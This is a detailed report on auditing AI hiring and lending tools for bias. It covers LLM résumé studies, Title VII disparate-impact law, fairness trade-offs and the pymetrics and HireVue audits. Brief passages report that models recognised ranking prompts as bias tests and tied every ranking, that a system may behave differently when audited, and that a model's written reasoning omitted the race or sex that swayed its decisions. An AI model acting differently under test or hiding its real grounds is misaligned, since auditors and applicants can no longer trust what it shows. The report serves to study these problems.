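Adding ordinary details about the employer can produce a gap where a simpler test found almost none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT résumés, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a short, generic prompt, the racial gap was close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 points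 more often than for White applicants with the same résumé. Averaged over four versions of the instruction, the gap reached about 12 points in some settings, and it reached 15 for particular combinations of model, setting and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

The effects of other changes would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the instructions also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

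More recent models have done well on short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented profiles for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and emergency medicine) and 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 in their favour. On average over these five models, that rules out a gap as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's in this test, though not a larger one under detailed prompts like those Karvonen and Marks used.

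Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the format of a test can make its result meaningless. When they asked the models to rank four copies of one profile under names suggesting four races, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie isn't evidence about race in particular. To get informative rankings, the researchers mixed profiles of different quality so that no single request looked like a test. Even then, being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by about a tenth of a place, roughly as much as any group gained from its names.

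Careless pairing of names and applications can exaggerate a difference, as happened in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. They then noticed that the Black names in that part of the test had been on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

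Results can also depend on the question put to the model. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average, by 1% to 3%, although most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for a phone screen. But the men's and women's versions also differed in wording. For example, one pair described the man as a "technical lead" and the woman as a "people manager". In a smaller test where only the name, title and pronouns differed, the man's version still received a higher estimate from three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one when they acted as a senior HR expert.

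An insurer therefore can't rely on a published result for the model it uses, even if the version is the same. It would have to run the test with its own job descriptions and instructions, and repeat it after changing either.

### Testing each decision separately

A paired test normally reports an average, which is of little use to a claims analyst who wants to know about her own application. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing every real decision. The program scores the application as submitted, then scores it again after the auditor has changed the protected characteristics, and any details that stand in for them, to those of the favoured group:

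Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one and s is the score. If the analyst gets 71 points and the altered version gets 76, Δ is −5. The method flags the decision for review because the second score is above the cut-off of 75 and the first is below it. Another woman whose score rises from 40 to 45 faces the same penalty, but the method does not flag her decision because both scores are below the cut-off.

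This could help an employer decide which rejections to reconsider. In Barach's experiments, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. But Barach counts people as harmed only if changing the selected details would reverse their rejection, so the 55% measures how efficiently the method finds the cases it is designed to find. The experiments also used census records on income and risk scores for criminal defendants, not hiring decisions.

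Barach acknowledges that the method misses any stand-in for race or sex that the auditor has not listed. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not equalise the groups, because the features Barach treated as merit were related to group membership.

Résumés contain many such features. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teachers' applications and could still predict race and sex from the text almost as well as before. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence from nine open-weight models. Word choice may be part of the reason. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research that found words such as "volunteered" more often in women's résumés and words such as "repaired" more often in men's.

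A tester can also change other personal details, such as a college affiliation, but the cause of the result is then harder to identify. Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and added membership of an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so this alone did not prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks then altered the models' internal calculations to suppress a pattern they had linked to race in separate data, and the gap shrank. That is fairly good evidence that race was involved, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial products rarely have.

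A gap between jobs is harder still to classify. If the auditor treats it as a qualification and leaves it in, Laura and Mark lose the same number of points and Δ is zero. If the auditor treats it as a stand-in for sex and removes it, Laura's score rises and the method may flag her rejection. The auditor has to choose before running the test, and the choice depends on whether the insurer has a good reason to care about gaps.

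## From a measured disparity to a finding of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act sets out how a court should decide whether an employer's reasons justify a measured disparity. A bias audit lacks most of the evidence the court would need to make that decision.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Suppose the insurer's program advances 50% of the men who apply to be claims analysts and 30% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.6, and thousands of people applied, so chance can't explain the gap. If one of the rejected women sues, the case has three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

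1. **Disparity and cause.** She must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Business necessity.** The insurer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the insurer succeeds, she can still win by showing that another practice would serve its needs with a smaller disparity and that it refuses to adopt it.

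The theory predates the 1991 text. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

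In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most of the unskilled jobs went to non-white workers and most of the better ones to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had not identified which hiring practice produced the imbalance. In 1991, Congress overrode another part of the decision but kept the requirement to identify a practice. It made an exception that lets a court treat an employer's whole decision process as one practice if the process cannot be separated into parts.

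A selection-rate audit improves on the cannery workers' evidence by isolating one tool from the rest of the hiring process, but it still covers only part of the first step. A published New York audit may combine several employers and jobs, whereas the applicant has to prove what the practice did at this insurer, normally for this job. The insurer can also argue that many of the women lacked a basic qualification, such as an adjuster's licence, and that the comparison should include only people who had it. And if the recruiter often ignored the scores, the program's selection rates would not show who got an interview.

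For business necessity, the insurer needs evidence about the job. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three ways of validating a selection test:

- **Criterion-related validity:** people who score higher do better at important parts of the work.
- **Content validity:** the test is a sample of the work itself, such as assessing a mock claim.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that the job has been shown to require.

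The insurer might, for example, follow 300 analysts for a year and check whether those with higher scores settled claims more accurately. It could not learn this from a table of selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether pymetrics's game scores predict performance, so even their job-by-job findings of adverse impact do not establish whether the employers could have justified that impact.

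The audit also cannot settle the third step, because it does not cover the other models the vendor might have sold.

### Federal policy since April 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs every agency to give low priority to enforcing this liability, and the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it.

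In a memo dated September 15, 2025, quoted in the National Law Review, the EEOC then told staff to close every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had until September 30 to close the charges, with limited exceptions, and until October 31 to send the workers letters allowing them to sue. A worker then had 90 days to sue and could no longer rely on the agency's investigators to obtain the employer's data.

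Other agencies have made similar changes. In December 2025, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* removed disparate impact from the department's rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Under the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan*, signed on June 4, 2026, the agency will not start or continue any disparate impact lawsuit.

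The legal opinion of June 9, 2026, came five days later. Lucas had asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office answered that they were not. It did not declare the statute itself void, but proposed a much narrower reading of each step:

| Step | What Title VII requires | How the Office of Legal Counsel reads it |
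|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice causes the disparity | The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused it, not outside factors or the employer's other practices |
| Business necessity | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job related |
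| Alternative | The employer refuses a less discriminatory practice | The applicant must prove that the alternative works equally well, taking cost into account, and a debatable case is not enough |

A main argument against disparate-impact liability is that fear of it pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. The usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable. In a 2015 housing case, the Court also warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

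The Office of Legal Counsel concludes from this that a disparity should matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the workers won despite a finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The office replies that the finding was doubtful, since the company had introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding and said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

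The opinion guides federal agencies but cannot amend Title VII, and courts do not have to follow it. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. The opinion also does not address disparate impact claims about age, which arise under a different statute. According to its agenda, the EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines on employee selection in November 2026, effective January 2027. Withdrawing them would remove the accepted method for proving that a test is valid, but an employer would still have to prove business necessity in court.

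The opinion creates a difficulty for vendors that try to reduce disparities, because the office considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could describe pymetrics's search for a model with a smaller racial gap. A vendor could answer that New Haven threw out the results of people who had already taken the exam, whereas pymetrics adjusts a model before anyone applies. In *Ricci*, the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. It is unclear how far that protects a vendor. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparities.

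### Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer and that 40 in each group would make good analysts. The program learned from a mostly male staff, so it recognises good male analysts fairly well but picks women more or less at random:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would make good analysts | 40 | 40 |
| Advanced by the program | 40 | 40 |
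| Good analysts among those advanced | 32 | 16 |
| Good analysts rejected | 8 of 40 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The impact ratio is 1, yet a good female analyst is three times as likely to be rejected as a good male one. If the insurer hires from these lists, the women it hires will do worse on average than the men, which may add to the damage by leading a manager to conclude that women are less suited to the job.

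An auditor could detect this problem by checking how accurately the program predicts performance in each group. But that check depends on what the auditor counts as good performance, and a poor choice can make a biased system look accurate.

A clear example of a misleading outcome comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more nursing time and easier access to appointments. They used records for about 6,100 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score without using race, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the extra help.

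The score was meant to identify the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did this well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health instead. At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

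The disparity arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Likely causes included poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The program correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, and the hospital treated the prediction as a sign that they needed less help. The researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

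To test whether the choice of outcome was responsible, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked as highest risk when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

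Employers face the same choice. The insurer could train its program to predict managers' ratings, the number of claims an analyst closes, or whether she stays for two years. If managers give women harder claims, the number closed will understate women's performance. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the outcome means the same thing for each group before asking how well the program predicts it.

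### The COMPAS dispute

Even when everyone accepts the outcome being predicted, a prediction can be fair in several ways, and these can conflict. This became widely known through an argument over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in several US states used its scores when deciding on bail or sentences.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. Both sides could point to accurate figures:

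| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe relied on the last row, where the figures for the two groups are roughly equal.

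In this data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a program cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness when these base rates differ. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

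For example, an insurer hiring analysts might use a program that gives each applicant a high or low score, and advance those with high scores. The scores are calibrated: in both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would make good analysts. Half of group A would make good analysts, but only 32% of group B would, perhaps because fewer of its members have worked in insurance.

| | Group A | Group B |
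|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High scorers | 50 | 20 |
| Good analysts among high scorers | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Low scorers | 50 | 80 |
| Good analysts among low scorers | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Good analysts rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The program treats the groups the same at a given score, but it rejects half of the good analysts in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. Group B's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4.

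Chouldechova's proof rests on an equation that follows from the definitions of the error rates:

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

- f is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the program advances.
- p is the share of the group who would make good analysts.
- v is the share of advanced applicants who would make good analysts.
- m is the share of good analysts whom the program rejects.

For group B, this gives (0.32 ÷ 0.68) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.5, or about 0.06, as in the table. If v and m were the same in both groups, f would have to differ unless the base rates p were equal or the program never advanced an unsuitable person.

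The insurer could try to equalise one of the error rates. To reject only 20% of group B's good analysts, it would have to advance a random 48 of the 80 low scorers as well. But then it would advance 62% of group B's unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% of group A's, and only 38% of the people it advanced from group B would make good analysts. It would also break the law, because since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex.

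The conflict that the theorem describes is not always this severe. If 50% of one group and 48% of the other were suitable, a program could come close to meeting every standard at once. The theorem also takes the base rates as given. In Broward County, "reoffended" meant that the police had charged someone again. If they charged Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates was an error in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of error in the costs of care.

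An auditor therefore has to choose a standard, and the choice depends on whose interests the audit is meant to protect. A good analyst who was rejected cares about how often the program rejects people like her. A recruiter wants a score of 80 to mean the same thing for everyone. New York's rule uses selection rates, which are practical because they require no data on job performance. The auditor should commit to a standard before seeing the results.

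### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate impact case avoids some of this argument, because the court asks whether a better model was available rather than whether the model is fair in the abstract. This is easier to find out for software than it was for written exams, since a developer can train hundreds of alternative models in a few days.

A common method is to add a penalty for the disparity to the quantity that the model minimises during training:

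total = prediction error + λ × disparity

When λ is zero, the developer gets the ordinary model. As λ rises, the gap shrinks but the model loses some accuracy. Developers can also remove inputs that add to the gap but contribute little to accuracy, or change the model's settings. They then compare the candidate models on data not used in the search.

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a company whose models help banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform had quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine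 its lending model. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

The monitors found no evidence that any of the model's inputs was a close stand-in for race. But the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than White applicants, and the gap was too large to be chance. The monitors therefore looked for alternative models and found some that reduced the disparity with only a small change in measured accuracy.

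The two sides disagreed about whether that change was acceptable. Any estimate of a model's accuracy has a margin of error, and the monitors proposed treating an alternative as comparable if its accuracy fell within the current model's margin. Upstart declined to adopt an alternative on that basis, arguing that even a slightly less accurate model would serve its business less well. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a resolution.

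Both positions have merit. Suppose the current model scores 0.720 on a measure of accuracy, with a margin from 0.714 to 0.726, and the alternative scores 0.717. The monitors would call the two comparable. But when both models are tested on the same loans, much of the chance variation affects them equally. The test may therefore measure the difference between them far more precisely than either score, so the 0.003 drop could be a real loss of accuracy.

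Accuracy scores can't show whether the loss in accuracy matters. The lender could convert the loss into money, for example $2 per loan, and compare that with the number of additional Black borrowers it would approve. Someone would still have to decide how much a smaller disparity is worth, since neither Title VII nor the lending laws give a figure. An employer in Upstart's position would probably win under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, because an applicant could not rely on an alternative whose cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable.

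Relman Colfax could test alternatives because Upstart had agreed to cooperate with the monitorship. An applicant who sues would have to obtain the model and its training data from a vendor with strong reasons to resist, and that vendor may never have looked for an alternative itself.

### Comparison with the human process

Vendors often reply that the program should be compared with the recruiters it replaces, not with a perfectly fair program. If recruiters at the insurer advanced women at 0.65 times the men's rate and the program advances them at 0.78 times, the program fails the four-fifths rule but is an improvement for women.

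This is a fair policy argument, since rejecting the program would leave the worse process in place. It is a weaker legal defence, because an employer must justify the practice it uses now, whatever it did before. The old process would matter mainly at the third step, where nobody could propose it as the less discriminatory alternative.

The comparison also needs like-for-like evidence. The ratio of about 0.67 from Bertrand and Mullainathan's invented résumés is not comparable with the ratio from an audit of real applicants, whose qualifications differ. It is better to assign real applicants at random to the old process or the new one, as two teams did in large experiments reported in 2025.

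In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters interviewed some applicants and an AI voice agent interviewed the others, but human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. In a survey, about 3% of them reported sex discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. That is encouraging, but the survey measured what applicants perceived, and discrimination by software may be harder to notice.

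In *Better Together*, Ada Aka, Emil Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either a traditional process that began with a résumé screen or one that included an AI-led video interview. Human interviewers then assessed the finalists from both groups without knowing which process had selected them. About 53% of the finalists from the AI process passed, compared with 29% from the traditional one.

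The AI process also tended to choose younger applicants with less experience. A New York audit would not reveal this, because the city does not require results by age. If an older applicant sued, the employer could use the higher pass rate to help argue business necessity, but the rate would not show that favoring younger people was needed to achieve it. A less discriminatory version might have found equally good finalists.

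Comparing one recruiter with one program misses the effect of many employers buying screening software from the same vendor. Recruiters at separate companies make separate mistakes, so an applicant whom one wrongly rejects has a fresh chance with the next, whereas shared software can repeat the same mistake at each employer. Bommasani and colleagues examined the 83,000 invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large employers, and found that the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what one would expect if each employer decided independently. In the pymetrics records, by contrast, 4% of the applicants who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would explain.

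They also used the stored game results to calculate how each applicant would have fared with every pymetrics model. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected for all of them, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A program could therefore be somewhat fairer than the average recruiter and still leave some people worse off, because one employer after another would judge them the same way.

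The insurer could make part of this comparison itself. Before relying on the program, it could send a random half of its applicants to recruiters who never see the scores, then compare the two halves on each group's selection rate and on the later performance of the people hired. Most employers could do this with their ordinary hiring records, but one that hires only a few analysts a year would wait a long time for a clear answer.

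## What outside auditors can see, and who pays them

The insurer can compare its program with its recruiters because it holds the hiring records. An outside auditor has only what the vendor or employer provides, which may be a login for submitting résumés, the code and training data, or records of real decisions.

### Three levels of access

Each kind of access supports some claims and leaves others out of reach:

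| Access | A claim the auditor could support | A claim out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting inputs and reading outputs | On these 400 résumés, the program scored women's names 0.6 points lower | The vendor took reasonable care to avoid bias |
| Inspecting code, documents and training data | The vendor did not train the model on race or sex | Men and women who applied to the insurer got through at similar rates |
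| Obtaining records of use | The program advanced women at 0.85 times the men's rate for this job last year | The same women would have done better under men's names |

Cen and Alur favour the first level as a minimum mainly because it tests the finished model. Two developers can train quite different models on the same data, so an auditor who sees only the data can't be sure how the model will treat anyone. Submitting inputs also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the same test after the vendor redesigns its model.

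Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have access to more than a system's outputs. Testing outputs can prove that a problem exists, but it can't prove that none does, because nobody can try every possible application. Even if a paired test on 400 résumés finds no sign that the insurer's program responds to sex, the program might still respond to it on the next résumé. The auditor would have stronger evidence after examining the program's internal calculations and finding no recoverable trace of the applicant's sex. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about whether a chatbot can tell conservative users from liberal ones, though they say the methods for checking are still imperfect.

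Cen and Alur assume that a system's answers to an auditor accurately reflect how it behaves in use, but it may behave differently during an audit.

An auditor with access to code and documents can find out where to look. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. This promoted emotional posts, and Facebook did not notice the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify the weighting. Similarly, an auditor who learned that a hiring program was trained on managers' ratings could ask the company to justify using them.

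Records of use cover the real applicants and reflect the employer's actual cut-off. But the vendor may have the scores and the employer the interview decisions, so the auditor may need both to cooperate. If either company extracts the records itself, the auditor also has to trust that none are missing.

Vendors often object that deeper access would put their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and on-site inspections. A vendor could also let auditors test a model remotely without letting them copy it.

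### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

The Northeastern University researchers who audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020 had mainly the second kind of access. Wilson and colleagues spent a day with the company's staff and received internal documents and eight "notebooks", the files in which its data scientists build and test models. One notebook was blank, and the other seven came from completed work for clients. pymetrics had picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The seventh came with the data used to train and test its model, and the researchers spent most of their time on it. Afterwards they watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had read.

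The researchers took several steps to protect their independence. pymetrics paid through a grant to the university. Wilson and colleagues call the payment "up-front", though they explain that it came in instalments over the summer. All the money arrived before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they put the contract and budget online.

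They set out to answer five questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe? | Yes |
| Do the models use race or sex directly? | No, and the training data also lacked obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying skewed data? | The researchers tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against careless or malicious staff? | Yes, and releasing a biased model on purpose would take two data scientists working together |
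| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data undermine the test? | Not to any important degree |

The last question was about missing data. Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics fills each gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups, and the groups played somewhat differently, so the median might have misrepresented them. The researchers filled the gaps in the test data in six other ways and retested one finished model. Several of these methods reproduced real players' data better than the median did, but the choice of method made little difference to the model's lowest impact ratio.

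Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule over other definitions of fairness, and not to test combinations of race and sex. As computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. pymetrics showed them confidential research on that point, and they urged the company to publish it. They also left out pymetrics' other products, models customised for particular clients, and the company's later checks on real applicants.

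The verdict therefore concerns pymetrics's standard procedure in the summer of 2020. The researchers did not examine how any finished model treated the applicants it later screened. That was not examined until Bommasani and colleagues analysed the records in 2026.

Readers can easily take the word "passed" to mean more than it does. Wilson and colleagues write that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", but a reader could miss that this refers to the vendor's own test group. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a generally careful comparison of early audits from Brookings, a Washington think tank, says the process "met a legal bar for non-discrimination", although the four-fifths rule is not the legal test. It also notes that the audit did not disclose specific bias statistics for finished models. Wilson and colleagues did plot the lowest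 ratio at each cut-off for one model, but gave no such figures for the other six.

### The audit of HireVue

The video-interview company HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, for a much narrower audit. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software used recorded interview answers and games to score applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest.

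In April and May 2020, ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed HireVue staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent applicants. It asked them how the software could fail and how failures would affect them. HireVue then drew up a list of fixes. According to Brookings, ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly.

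The interviews still produced some findings that a table of impact ratios would have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and the rate differed by ethnicity. This was largely because minority applicants gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA does not report whether the applicants got better results. HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment, and a ratio calculated from completed assessments would leave those people out.

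ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It warned that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict, for example, sales at a particular employer. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes were in place.

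HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion and called the audited product "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written. A company blog post, *Industry leadership*, also calls the product representative. Readers could check ORCAA's report only through HireVue, the client. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed them to HireVue to download the report, and Brookings reports that HireVue had put it behind a nondisclosure agreement.

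Readers could also credit the audit with HireVue's removal of facial analysis, which had already begun. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) links the two in its headline, but HireVue says it removed the feature from new assessments early in 2020 for unrelated reasons. ORCAA confirms that the removal began before its audit.

HireVue's second audit had a different focus. *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (Landers, 2021) compared the company's assessments with professional standards for hiring tests. An employer who hears that a product has been "audited" should therefore ask what the auditor was looking for.

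### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Both pymetrics and HireVue chose and paid their auditors. Brookings points out that a firm that depends on such fees has to keep finding clients, and a strict auditor may find few. Academics with other sources of income did the more thorough of the two audits. Two cases are very weak evidence that an auditor's income affects its rigor, but the incentive to be lenient is hard to deny.

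Accountants face the same incentive, but stronger restraints. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, and investors can sue an accountant whose negligence allows a fraud. A bias auditor who misses discrimination risks much less. Rejected applicants rarely learn that a program treated them unfairly, and if one sued the company and won, the auditor would not normally share the liability.

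Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a related problem, known in finance as opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. They work for BABL AI, the firm that checked Harver's tests in 2025, so they know the market firsthand. They write that little or nothing stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass. An auditor of New York hiring tools that sets itself stricter independence rules than the city requires risks losing business.

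The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to describe a company getting credit from an inadequate audit without doing the work. One of its examples is the outside assessments that the Federal Trade Commission often requires from companies that settle privacy cases. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services in the same period. The pymetrics audit has a little of the same weakness because the company chose the standard, but federal agencies had written it.

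The main reply is that auditors often cannot get the data without the company's cooperation. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors whom a company hires from third parties, such as journalists and regulators, who do not need its consent but often get very little access. A journalist who sent invented applications to the insurer would learn at most which ones led to a call, and would never see a score. Wilson and colleagues argue that an agreement to keep code and data confidential lets independent experts examine them without exposing the company's secrets to a competitor. They also defend taking payment, because if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and universities would be asking graduate students to work for nothing.

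Paid auditors can also criticize their clients severely. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from a team that included a partner at Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. In 2020, the team published an 89-page report that called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights".

An audit done with the company's cooperation can therefore be honest, but the terms matter. Brookings proposes that the company pay in full before it sees the results and have no other financial relationship with the auditor. It also proposes that the auditor be free to publish everything except narrowly defined secrets, and examine a representative sample of models. The pymetrics audit came close to meeting these terms. But Brookings also says auditors should generally not assume good faith, and Wilson and colleagues assumed that the material they received was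 representative. The company had drawn the random sample of notebooks itself, and the live demonstration was only a partial check.

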